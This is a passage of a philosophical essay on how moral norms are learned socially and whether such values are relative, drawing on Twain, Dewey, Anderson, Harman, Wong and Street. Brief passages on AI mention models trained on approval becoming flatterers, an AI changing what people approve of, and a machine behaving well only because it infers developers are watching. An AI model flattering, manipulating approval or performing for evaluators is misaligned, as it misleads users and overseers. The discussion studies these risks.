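A stronger pull always leaves the person further behind, and an assistant that updates faster does less damage. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated populations of people who were influenced by both their assistants and one another. After a sudden change in conditions, populations with a strong pull took longer to recover. When the change was extreme, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted. Its members kept using their assistants because people in the model stop using an assistant when it disagrees with them, and these assistants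 agreed with their users about values that no longer suited anyone's circumstances.

The model is useful because it shows that a machine could learn people's values accurately and still harm them. But this conclusion depends heavily on how Tomašev and colleagues set up the model. The assistant can only pull people towards their own past, so a stronger pull necessarily slows their change. Real systems can pull the other way. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. An assistant that gave the children a good argument for letting the boy on crutches go first might speed up the change. Other systems might push everyone towards their makers' preferences, which the model does not cover.

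The "best" values in the model are also only those that fit current conditions, so someone who lags behind a society that is becoming crueller is not making a moral mistake. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim, and note that resisting a social change may sometimes be a moral duty.

### Is predicting a norm the same as holding it?

Like the card cheat, a machine may perceive a norm without accepting it. When GPT-4.5 estimates how Americans would rate cursing in church, it shows that it has perceived the norm, but the task doesn't require it to give the norm any weight.

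The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers an explanation of what the cheat lacks. In two blog posts from 2025, beginning with *Social drives 1*, he proposes that a circuit in the human brain produces several kinds of reward in response to other people. One is "Sympathy Reward", and another is "Approval Reward", which makes it feel good when others like or admire us. He thinks much of people's norm-following and status-seeking comes from this circuit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes the related argument that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is how norms began to spread. That paper uses "norm" for any regularity in behaviour, so it explains less than it may seem to about why people think an act is wrong.

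Byrnes compares the desire for approval with curiosity. A perfectly calculating agent would explore whenever it expected to learn something useful, but people explore because they enjoy it. Likewise, a calculating agent would behave well only when a good reputation was worth having. Most people want others' good opinion for its own sake, so they have some reason to behave well even when they could gain by cheating. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have little of this desire and little sympathy, although they may know the norms as well as anyone.

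This would explain why people feel bound by norms, and it fits Tufts's emphasis on praise. It does not explain where a norm came from, since people must already approve of something before others can seek their approval. Wanting approval also falls short of having a moral sense. Smith distinguished the love of praise from the love of being praiseworthy. A girl who wants only praise will wait her turn while others are watching, and may lie about it afterwards, whereas a girl who wants to deserve praise would be ashamed to receive it for a turn she had not given up.

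When developers train machines by rewarding answers that people like, the result is often flattery, as Kazeev and Phan describe. Byrnes himself has strong concerns that giving a very capable AI something like Approval Reward would not make it safe, though he says he has no proof. It might be easier for such an AI to change what people approve of than to do what they already approve of.

A machine that holds a norm should follow it even when breaking it would earn more reward, and should object when somebody else is the victim of a violation. But a machine could also do both because it had worked out that its developers were looking for this. Its behaviour would then fit several explanations, like that of a man who always lets others go first. Engineers can run an experiment on the machine that nobody can run on the man, by training copies of it with different rewards and seeing which ones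 still give way when they lose something by it.

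## How can anyone learn that a practice is wrong?

Mark Twain grew up in Missouri, a slave state. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, quotes his recollection that as a schoolboy he was not aware of anything wrong with slavery. Nobody criticized it in his hearing, and the local preachers read out Bible texts in its favour. If people get their moral sense from living with others, it is hard to see how a boy in that town could have learned that slavery was wrong. This is the conformity objection to social accounts:

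1. On a social account, people take the standards they judge by from the practices they grow up in.
2. To judge one of those practices wrong, they need a standard that it fails to meet.
3. In a thoroughly unjust society, the practices teach only standards that the injustice meets.
4. So people who grow up there cannot come to judge it unjust.

But some people, including Twain, did learn that a practice their society accepted was wrong. An intuitionist can say that these people saw a moral truth directly. Someone who thinks values are learned from social practice has to show either that social life teaches people more than their society's official rules, or that in almost every society, some standards do not support its injustices.

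### Huck's conscience

In Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach free territory, Huck feels guilty and asks himself what poor Miss Watson ever did to him that he should help her property run away. Jim says that if he can't buy his children out of slavery he will steal them, and Huck is horrified. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting runaways then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft convinced that he has done wrong.

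Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's *reasons* favour returning Jim. He has only a feeling against it, which makes him weak at the crucial moment. Afterwards Huck gives up on morality, because he can't imagine any morality except the one he learned. On this reading, the objection is right about Huck's judgment, since he does the right thing without ever learning that slavery is wrong.

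Bennett thinks people can do better than Huck by checking their principles against their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War an enthusiastic soldier. After what he saw there, including a man choking to death on gas, Owen called it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle, since a mother who can't bear to hand her screaming, sick child to the doctor may be acting wrongly.

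This remedy can fail because a society can train people's sympathies too. Bennett himself describes the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who thought that the saints in heaven would feel no pity for the damned because pity would not be fitting. Bennett believed that Heinrich Himmler felt sympathy for the people he murdered and overrode it. Holton replies that Himmler restricted decency to "those of our own blood" in the speech Bennett quotes, and that there is no evidence he felt anything for his victims. If Holton is right, a bad morality can remove the feelings that Bennett wants to use to check it.

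Holton also disagrees with Bennett about Huck. When Twain read the scene aloud on a tour that began in 1895, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. He introduced the scene as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". He made these additions about ten years after the novel, so they may show what he had come to think of Huck rather than what he first wrote. But they fit his memory of seeing, at age ten, a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore because the slave had done something awkwardly. Twain believed the man had a right to do it, but it seemed "somehow wrong" in a way he could not have explained.

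If Huck half knows that betraying Jim would be wrong, he probably learned it from Jim. They have travelled together, relied on each other and kept their promises, and neither can simply give the other orders on a raft. Their friendship is as much a part of Huck's social life as anything he heard in Missouri. The objection treats society as a single teacher, but children deal with many people on different terms. Still, Huck may learn from this friendship only that *Jim* should go free. To condemn slavery, he would need a more general standard, which would put him at odds with nearly everyone he knew.

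### Baldwin's final conflict and Dewey's answer

Baldwin (1897), in *Social and Ethical Interpretations in Mental Development*, thought that a moral sense formed by society could still disagree with society. He believed that every accepted rule began as one person's private conviction and gradually spread to others, so at any moment some people's convictions are ahead of the rules. A man who disagrees with society about what would be clever or useful can try to persuade others, but Baldwin writes that "nothing can be done" if his protest is a moral one.

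Baldwin thought the reformer can't argue for his view, because moral conviction does not rest on argument. Earlier in the book, he says that a person who pronounces conduct right "has no reasons" for doing so. Society can only listen to the reformer, who may be a prophet, a fanatic or a fraud. It ought not to silence him, because it discovers what it thinks through people like him.

This explains how a new standard can enter a society, but not how anyone can tell a good standard from a bad one. In the 1850s, some white Southerners campaigned to reopen the Atlantic slave trade. Like the abolitionists, they opposed existing law, and they were just as sincere.

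In his *Review of Social and Ethical Interpretations in Mental Development*, Dewey argued that the conflict looks hopeless only because Baldwin treats a moral conviction as a thought that other people either copy or ignore. Dewey saw a conviction as a proposal for acting differently, which people can judge by its "power of social solution and synthesis", meaning whether acting on it settles conflicts in what they do together. He compared the reformer to a scientist whose hypothesis contradicts accepted knowledge. The hypothesis and the accepted knowledge are in tension until somebody tests the hypothesis, but nobody thinks the tension is permanent. The children at the slide could let the boy on crutches go first for an afternoon and see whether the quarrels stop.

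Huck's town would be more peaceful if he returned Jim, just as a household may run smoothly because the daughters do all the washing-up. Dewey's test condemns slavery only if Jim is one of the people whose conflicts need settling, and Huck's neighbours would have denied that he was.

### Mead's wider community

Mead's theory seems especially open to the conformity objection, because on his account people judge themselves by their group's attitude. He replied that they can appeal from their own group to a larger one. In *Mind, Self, and Society* he describes a person who defies everyone around him by answering to a higher community, which includes the voices of the past and the future. An abolitionist in Missouri could ask how slavery would look to a community in which the enslaved had a say, even though no such community yet existed there.

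A larger community is not always a better one. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required people in the free states to help catch those who had escaped. An Illinois farmer hiding a fugitive would have found the wider community of the United States less merciful than his own village. Mead needs a community widened to include the people a practice affects but leaves out. Even then, an imaginary community can't correct the person imagining it, and many slaveholders sincerely imagined that the people they owned were grateful.

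### The critic who stays inside

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) that critics do not have to look beyond their own society for moral standards. His model is the prophet Amos, who denounced Israelites for cheating and oppressing the poor while they kept up their religious festivals. Amos reminded his listeners of a covenant they already claimed to live by, rather than inventing a new morality.

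Walzer thought critics can nearly always find standards that rulers profess but don't meet, because rulers have to justify themselves to the people they rule. On this view, moral progress consists largely of applying old principles to people they had left out. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, did this in 1852 when he asked a white audience what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave. Baldwin noticed something similar about lynching, which American society condemned "by its better public utterances" but continued to commit. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams draws on Walzer to argue that movements such as abolitionism have been sources of moral inquiry as well as political action.

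The best objection is that people can often use a society's standards to defend a practice as well as to criticize it. Huck believes that honesty and gratitude, which are good standards, both require him to give Jim up. The preachers of Twain's boyhood also claimed to be interpreting a text that everyone accepted. Walzer says the critic offers a *better* interpretation, but he has to explain what makes it better. If it is better because it fits more of what people in the society believe, the preachers' interpretation may have been the better one in Missouri. If it is better because it is more just, the critic is relying on a view about justice that didn't come from the interpretation.

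### Progress as solving a problem

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that people began to make moral rules to remedy a social problem. Our ancestors cared about each other enough to live in small groups, but not enough to do so peacefully. One member often ignored what another needed, and the group had to spend time and effort repairing the damage. Kitcher calls such cases altruism failures. In his view, a change in the rules is progress if it makes them a better remedy for these failures. Nobody needs to know what a perfect morality would look like, just as doctors can find a better treatment for malaria without an idea of perfect health.

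Kitcher's test is more definite than Dewey's. A slave patrol may prevent unrest in a county, but Kitcher can say that it only suppresses the symptoms of an altruism failure, because the owners still ignore what the enslaved people want. By his standard, abolition was progress because it reduced this enormous failure.

But a slaveholder could accept this whole history and still ask why he should care what rules were originally for. People have since put them to other uses, such as pleasing God or growing cotton, and he may think those uses more important. To answer him, Kitcher needs the premise that ignoring other people's needs is bad. His history may explain why nearly everyone accepts that premise to some degree, but the origin of a standard doesn't settle whether anyone ought to follow it. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher gives more weight to discussion that includes everyone a practice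 affects. The argument that those people should speak for themselves, rather than have someone imagine what they would say, comes mainly from Elizabeth Anderson.

### Anderson on power and abolition

Calling the end of slavery progress seems to assume that slavery was wrong, which is the claim in question. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging such a change by how it came about. If people reached a new norm by learning, for instance by correcting a bias or trying a different way of living, we have reason to think the new norm is better.

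Her main case is the abolition of slavery. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she opens a lecture on it with John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace". Newton captained slave ships, and years of deep private piety did not give him any moral scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

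Anderson blames unaccountable power. People who can enforce whatever they want find it very hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* recounts Anderson's example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who rightly accepted that human rights rule out slavery but wanted to end it gradually. He relied on invented claims that freed people would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters, who had tortured and raped them, could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

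In the other example, white people saw that freed people would not work long hours on plantations and concluded that they were unfit for freedom. The freed people were growing food for their families, recovering from injuries and refusing to work under a master. White people who admired a man for being his own boss did not recognize the same ideal when black people acted on it.

Anderson's remedy is that dominated people must be able to contest the rules, through actions as well as words. In the French Caribbean and the American South, enslaved people escaped, broke tools and fought back against violent masters. In response, the authorities eventually granted some rights, including Saturday afternoons off and permission to make formal complaints. Black soldiers made it harder to claim that black people were incapable of freedom. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines Haiti,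 Jamaica and the United States after emancipation and concludes that freed people's own demands led to greater freedom than many white abolitionists would have arrived at by argument alone.

Tam objects that Anderson's account does not fit the British campaign against the slave trade, one of Anderson's central examples. The people who founded the campaign's main society in 1787, signed its petitions and gave up sugar were mostly white Britons. They spoke for the enslaved, who did not take part directly or as equals. Tam also doubts that the British public had to discover that slavery was wrong, since many people arguably knew it already. Tam thinks they went along with the trade because of a shared commitment to British honour, and that the campaigners won by persuading them that honour now required abolishing it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*,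 traces the timing of the movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which also suggests that more than moral learning was involved.

Tam slightly overstates the absence of the enslaved. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789 and travelled around Britain promoting it. But he and a few others were far from equal participants, so her objection to the British case mostly stands. It weakens the general claim less, because the evidence about Condorcet and freed people's labour doesn't depend on what moved British petitioners.

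Infants and animals can't contest how they are treated, yet people have improved the laws that protect them, so protest by the victims can't be the only way to correct a bias. Anderson also can't avoid moral assumptions entirely. Slaveholders fought for their interests too, and we can call one side's influence a correction and the other's a distortion only if we already think that certain people's claims deserve a hearing. But that assumption is much weaker than the assumption that slavery is wrong, so her approach still makes some progress.

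### Harms that a practice hides

People can contest a harm only if they notice it. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that the shared meanings that come with a practice make some things easy to see and others hard. In one of her examples, parents tell their daughter not to wear a crop top to school, and she answers that crop tops are cute. By the standards of the girls in her class, she is right. Her parents may think the fashion teaches girls to value themselves for how they look to boys. But a girl who has only "cute" and "not cute" to judge by has no way to state that objection, so the discussion leaves out her interest in being valued for other things.

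On this view, people may not be able to learn that a practice is wrong just by reasoning better with the concepts they already have. Members of the women's groups of the late 1960s and 1970s compared their experiences and found that many of them shared troubles that each had blamed on herself. They could not describe a practice that caused those troubles until they had made this comparison.

A critic who claims to see an interest that the daughter denies is in much the same awkward position as Bosanquet's ruler, whom Hobhouse accused of claiming to know what citizens really want. She may simply like the top. A reasonable check is whether she comes to recognize the harm after hearing the explanation, when she is free to reject it. This check can fail, because a persuasive critic can also talk someone into a grievance.

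### Obeying a rule without accepting it

Turiel thinks that people in subordinate positions often notice the harm. In 1994 he and Cecilia Wainryb published interviews with members of a Druze community in Israel where husbands and fathers had authority over much of what women did. Most of the women and girls thought it unfair for a man to restrict his wife or daughter in this way. Many still said she should obey, because he might beat or divorce her. Turiel also draws on the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, who lived with Bedouin families in Egypt and described how women kept secrets from the men and resisted arranged marriages.

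If he is right, the conformity objection rests on a false assumption, that people who follow a practice have absorbed its standards. A wife and a husband live under the same rule but experience it very differently, and she may learn that it is unfair because it restricts her. Or she may just dislike it. As at the slide, her objection would be better evidence that she thinks the rule is unfair if she made it on someone else's behalf, especially if she is a mother-in-law who could impose the restriction herself. Some women do endorse such rules, so Haslanger and Turiel could each be right about different people.

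Obedience is weak evidence that someone accepts a rule when refusal is punished. Suppose a woman who accepts a rule enforced by beatings obeys it 99 times in 100, while a woman who thinks it unfair but fears a beating obeys it 97 times in 100. An observer who starts with even odds and watches a woman obey twenty times should put the odds that she accepts the rule at only about 3 to 2. If the observer instead started with even odds and saw a single refusal, the odds would be 3 to 1 that she thinks the rule unfair. An observer who ignores the threat will take each act of obedience as a sign of approval, and so will a machine that infers values from choices, unless its makers have told it what would happen to her if she refused.

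Asking people helps only if the observer asks the right ones. If 45 of the 50 men in a village and 10 of its 50 women think a rule is fair, someone who interviews only the men will report 90 percent support, when the true figure is 55 percent. An anthropologist who studied Twain's home town through its newspapers, sermons and white families would have found hardly any opposition to slavery. Twain wrote that if the slaves themselves objected to it, "they were wise and said nothing". To learn what they thought, she would have had to speak to them in private, when they had no reason to fear that their owners would find out what they said, and to count every escape as evidence.

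## Are socially formed values relative to agents?

Suppose the anthropologist did speak in private to everyone in Twain's home town, and learned exactly what the slaveholders valued and what the people they owned valued. She might conclude that slavery was right for the slaveholders and wrong for the enslaved, and that there was nothing more to say. This would be moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to some group's or person's standards. People often arrive at it from one of three other claims that are much easier to defend:

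- *Variation.* Different groups value different things.
- *Origin.* People get their values from the groups they live in.
- *Agent-relativity.* Some reasons cannot be stated without referring back to the person who has them, such as a mother's reason to look after her own child.

None of these entails relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) notes that people most often associate the term with an empirical thesis about moral disagreement, but one side of a disagreement can be wrong, as in the centuries-long dispute over whether the earth moves. Groups can also behave differently while agreeing on a principle. The English drive on the left and the French on the right, but both may accept that one ought to drive on the side set by local law and custom.

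Learning a value from society doesn't entail that the value holds only relative to that society. A girl may learn from her teacher that seven eights are fifty-six, but this is true outside her school too. Inferring relativism from a value's origin would be a form of the genetic fallacy. A reason may also be agent-relative without depending on what a society thinks. If each mother has a special reason to feed her own child, that may be true of mothers everywhere.

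### Two parents and one dose

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, made agent-relativity precise in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He gave reasons a general form, roughly that every person has a reason to promote whatever has a certain feature. He then asked whether a full description of that feature has to refer back to the person who has the reason.

Suppose two children have the same dangerous fever and there is only one dose of medicine. Anna is the mother of one child and Ben is the father of the other. Consider two principles:

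- Everyone has a reason to see that a sick child gets the medicine.
- Everyone has a reason to see that *his or her own* sick child gets the medicine.

The reason in the first principle is agent-neutral. It gives Anna and Ben the same aim, which either child's recovery would serve equally well. The reason in the second is agent-relative and gives them conflicting aims. In *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, Buckland distinguishes the two by whether the reason includes an indexical relation between the agent and the object of concern, the sort that "my" expresses.

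Nagel first called agent-relative reasons "subjective" and agent-neutral ones "objective", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains. The labels were unfortunate, because Anna's reason need not be subjective. She and Ben can accept the same principle, and each can see that the other's reason is as good as their own. A nurse with no child of her own in the room has only the agent-neutral reason, so she may give the dose to whichever child is sicker.

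In the early 1980s the economist Amartya Sen proposed that the *value* of an outcome can also depend on who is assessing it, which he called evaluator relativity. The outcome in which only Anna's child recovers would be better from Anna's position and worse from Ben's. Sen had in mind something more like visual perspective than relativism. He later pointed out that the sun and the moon look about the same size to anyone on earth, whatever they believe. Similarly, anyone in Anna's position ought to prefer that her child recover, and would be making a mistake if she didn't care. It isn't obvious that calling the outcome "better from Anna's position" adds much to saying that she has a reason to prefer it, but neither claim's truth depends on her society's standards.

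Many values people learn from social practice are agent-relative in this harmless sense. A child learns to stand by her own friends, keep her own promises and play for her own team.

### Harman's visitors from space

Relativism therefore needs an argument of its own. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman gave one in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015). He compared "wrong" with "large". A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. Similarly, Harman thought that an act can be wrong for someone to do only in relation to an agreement. A group has an agreement, in his sense, if each member intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well, even if they have never put it into words.

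He applied this only to what he called inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought not to have done something. Calling a person evil or an institution unjust is not an inner judgment. Suppose that intelligent beings from outer space land on earth and care nothing for human life. People would resist them and call them enemies, but Harman thought it would be odd to say that the visitors *ought* not to hurt anyone. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

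1. To say that someone morally ought to do something implies that she has a reason to do it, and that the speaker endorses this reason.
2. A person's reasons come from her goals, desires and intentions. Rationality alone does not supply any.
3. So an inner judgment assumes that the speaker, the audience and the person they are judging share certain motivating attitudes.
4. The visitors do not share the relevant attitudes with human beings.
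5. So human beings cannot properly say that the visitors ought to spare them.

Harman said the same about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up despising everyone outside the "family" and has orders to kill a bank manager. He also thought it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, and not only because the crime was so terrible. Stalin also murdered millions, but someone who believes he did it in anguish, to prevent a worse disaster, can say without oddness that he ought not to have done it.

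Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, offers a simpler explanation of why it sounds odd to tell the gangster "You ought not to kill Ortcutt". The gangster would understand and agree if somebody told him "You ought to kill Ortcutt", so the negative must make sense too. It sounds odd only because there is no point in saying it to him. There could be a point in saying "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" to a third person who wonders whether a contract to kill is a promise that one has to keep. By contrast, it would be senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian.

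Harman could answer that the judgment about the gangster makes sense but is false. His case would then depend on step 2, which he openly assumed. One objection is that Harman confuses having a reason with being motivated by it. The philosopher William Frankena distinguished reasons that motivate a person from reasons that justify an act. The visitors may have no motivating reason to spare a child and still have a justifying one, because she would otherwise suffer.

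In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman replied that nobody had shown the word "reason" to be ambiguous. He also thought the distinction was circular. A justifying reason was supposed to be a reason to think that one ought to do something, but to think that one ought to do something is to think that one has a reason to do it.

This works against Frankena's definition, but a critic can instead define a reason as anything that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves the agent. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. It is hard to believe that he has no reason to avoid the agony. Harman makes an exception for people who are ignorant, confused or irrational. But this man knows all the facts and his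 preferences are consistent, so Harman would have to explain what makes them irrational.

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes asking his students about Martians who have no reason at all to refrain from harming people. Some students said it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others said it would be, but gave this up when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain. A third group thought he had meant no *selfish* reason, and could not see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman suggests using such answers to tell who is a relativist. The answers also suggest that the example can't settle the dispute over relativism, since anyone who thinks that suffering gives everybody a reason not to cause it will reject his description of the Martians.

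If step 2 is right, though, variation does matter. In the 1978 paper, Harman argues that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, poor reasoning or a mental defect. He then claims that some people, without any such failing, reject demands that apply to others. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who reported that the Hopi did not accept as strong a demand against making animals suffer as middle-class Americans did. Together these claims imply that different people are subject to different moral demands, with no deeper shared demand to explain the difference. The evidence for the second claim is thin because, as Turiel argued against Shweder, an apparent moral difference may come from different beliefs about the facts.

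Relativism also seems to make some disagreements disappear. Jack says eating meat is wrong and Jill says it isn't. On Harman's view both can be right, just as a man in a chair can be at rest relative to the room and moving relative to Saturn. But Jack and Jill think they are contradicting each other. Harman replies that people who talk this way normally presuppose that they share a morality, and that they should stop talking this way if they discover they don't. This is hard to accept, because an abolitionist who discovered how little he shared with a planter would have to stop telling the planter to free his slaves on the grounds that he ought to.

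### Several true moralities, but not any morality

David Wong, another American philosopher, defends a more moderate relativism. According to a review of his *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and circumstances limit which moralities can be true. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong writes of "true or most justified" moralities because a morality may be more like an admonition, which is neither true nor false but can be more or less well taken.

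According to New Books Network's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong's argument starts from the idea that moralities developed in human cultures to promote and regulate cooperation between people, and to give each person a coherent set of motives. More than one morality can do this well. Suppose a woman gets a good job offer abroad while her parents are growing frail. She may be expected to stay under a tradition that puts relationships and community first, but free to go under one that puts personal autonomy first. People can live and work together under either, and Wong thinks neither has to be mistaken. But a code that let people break any promise that became inconvenient would fail, because nobody could rely on anyone else.

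An obvious objection is that slave societies also cooperate, after a fashion. Wong answers that an adequate morality must be justifiable, without falsehoods, to the people whose interests it subordinates. This requirement rules out most actual defences of slavery, which depended on false claims about the enslaved. But it rules out more than the need for cooperation alone would, so it needs a separate defence.

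### What do sixty societies praise?

Wong's limits would be more plausible if moralities everywhere had something in common. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested whether they do. They used the mathematics of situations in which everyone can gain by working together to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already have. They predicted that people in every culture would consider all seven good.

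They then looked for moral judgments of these behaviours in the ethnographic records of 60 societies. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world.

The only exception came from Chuuk, a Pacific island group, where people were said to admire a man who stole openly because it showed he feared nobody. Curry and his colleagues could explain this as a case where bravery outweighed respect for property. Under their theory, people condemn a form of cooperation only when it interferes with a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since one can nearly always find a larger form of cooperation at stake.

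The categories are also very broad. Revenge counts as reciprocity, and obeying a superior counts as cooperation even if the superior rules by force. Two societies could value all seven behaviours and still disagree about most hard cases. For example, an official may have to choose between his cousin and a better-qualified stranger. People in one society may despise him for neglecting his family if he chooses the stranger, while people in the other may despise him for being unfair if he chooses his cousin. Because the coders looked only for cooperation, they could not find out how much of a society's morality concerns something else, such as what a widow may eat.

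Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to 256 societies by using a computer to search for words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. The computer's results agreed well with the earlier hand coding, but that agreement doesn't show that the hand coding was right. Both studies also depend on what ethnographers chose to write down and whom they talked to. Counting words is also a crude way to tell whether people admire something, such as obedience, or only tolerate it.

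Societies can share a value and still apply it differently. A study by Clark Barrett and colleagues, discussed in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), found that small-scale societies vary in how much a person's intentions affect moral judgments of their actions. The commentary points out that people everywhere may consider intentions, but not in the same way or in every case.

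These surveys are good evidence against the idea that moralities vary without limit, and they fit Wong's view well. They are much weaker evidence against Harman's view, which requires only that some moral differences would remain despite reasoning and information. Even complete agreement would not refute relativism. A moral framework shared by everyone on earth would still be only one of the possible frameworks, just as the standard of rest shared by everyone in a room is only one of the possible standards.

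### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution explains moral agreement between cultures better than the idea that people everywhere have discovered the same moral truths. She is arguing against realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

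Ancestors who felt drawn to protect their children and return favours left more descendants than those who did not. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street accepts that culture and reflection have also shaped what people value, but thinks they worked on inclinations that natural selection had already influenced. A realist must then say how natural selection is related to the truth about value, and Street thinks neither possible answer works:

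- *There is no relation.* Then people who hope that their values are true are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They could arrive only by luck. Reflection would not help, because people can test their values only against other values with the same history.
- *Selection favoured people who could grasp the truth.* This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Valuing their children made our ancestors look after them, which left more descendants whether or not the value was true. In the same way, a hand jerks back from a hot stove without perceiving any truth about what it ought to do.

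Street thinks many of our values are true, and that this would be an astonishing coincidence if their truth had nothing to do with our attitudes, so she concludes that it must depend on them. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she does after making all her values consistent. She can then be wrong about her reasons, but a creature with a very different history could have very different reasons. Values that people learn socially raise the same problem of coincidence. If playmates teach a child whatever keeps their games going, a realist, who thinks that what is right does not depend on our attitudes, has to explain why that should also be right.

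Some realists defend the idea that selection tracked the truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. David Enoch offers a different reply, which assumes that survival is usually good. People who valued survival left more descendants, so natural selection led people to value something that is in fact good. The match between what they value and what is good is then not luck, even though survival's being good played no part in the process and nobody had to perceive it.

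Street can object that this reply assumes that survival is valuable, which is the sort of belief that selection would have given people whether or not it was true. She would be right, but it may be too much to ask anyone to defend all their values without relying on any of them. People can't show that their senses are reliable without using their senses either. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, describes a related reply. If Street's argument disproves realism about reasons for action, it should also disprove realism about reasons for *belief*, and few people think that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes.

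Some realists don't need selection to have tracked the truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids Street's dilemma for this reason, but then faces another version of it. So Street's argument doesn't refute realism, but it does show that realists can't treat the spread of a value as evidence for it without first asking what else would have made it spread.

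### Do a group's norms bind a visitor?

A stranger visiting the town can learn that men there take off their hats in church and that nobody speaks to a woman who has left her husband. He can know both rules as well as any resident does.

On almost any view, he has some reason to take off his hat. Keeping it on would offend people who have done him no harm, which he presumably doesn't want to do. The rule matters to him much as French traffic law matters to an English driver in France. The rule is a fact about where he is, and it gives him a reason because of something he already values.

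The theories differ on the other rule. For a realist, the whole town's belief in shunning the woman does not make it right to shun her. If shunning her is cruel, both the stranger and the residents have a reason to speak to her.

On Harman's view, the stranger has no moral obligation to follow either rule unless he shares the town's agreement. He can still tell a resident, "As a member of this church, you ought to take off your hat". Harman's own example is someone who says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek but proposes to hit back himself. But the view also exempts outsiders from blame. If a stranger who cares for nobody in the town decides to burn down the church, the residents can fight him and call him an enemy, but they can't properly say that he ought not to do it.

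Wong can avoid that result because he thinks a person can have a moral reason unconnected to his own motives, as long as it connects with motives that human beings generally have. The arsonist would then have a reason to stop even if it did not move him. As for the rule about the woman, Wong would ask whether the town could justify it to her without telling her anything false. If it could, the rule might belong to a true morality, though not necessarily to the stranger's.

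On Street's view, whether the stranger has reason to respect the town's customs depends on the stranger's own values and what follows from them on reflection. Two visitors who had learned the same things about the town could therefore have different reasons. A visitor who valued nothing that the customs affected would have no reason to respect them. But if Curry and his colleagues are right about how much people everywhere have in common, most human visitors do value something the customs affect.

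Some of the town's norms may be agent-relative, and these give a visitor different reasons than they give residents. If families there tend the graves of their own dead, a stranger walking through the churchyard has no such reason to weed them. He still has a reason not to trample the flowers, because he can see what the graves mean to the families.

He may also settle in the town and one day feel embarrassed that he has kept his hat on in an empty church. Harman could say that he has joined the agreement and that the residents' "ought" now applies to him. A realist would ask whether he has also stopped speaking to the woman.
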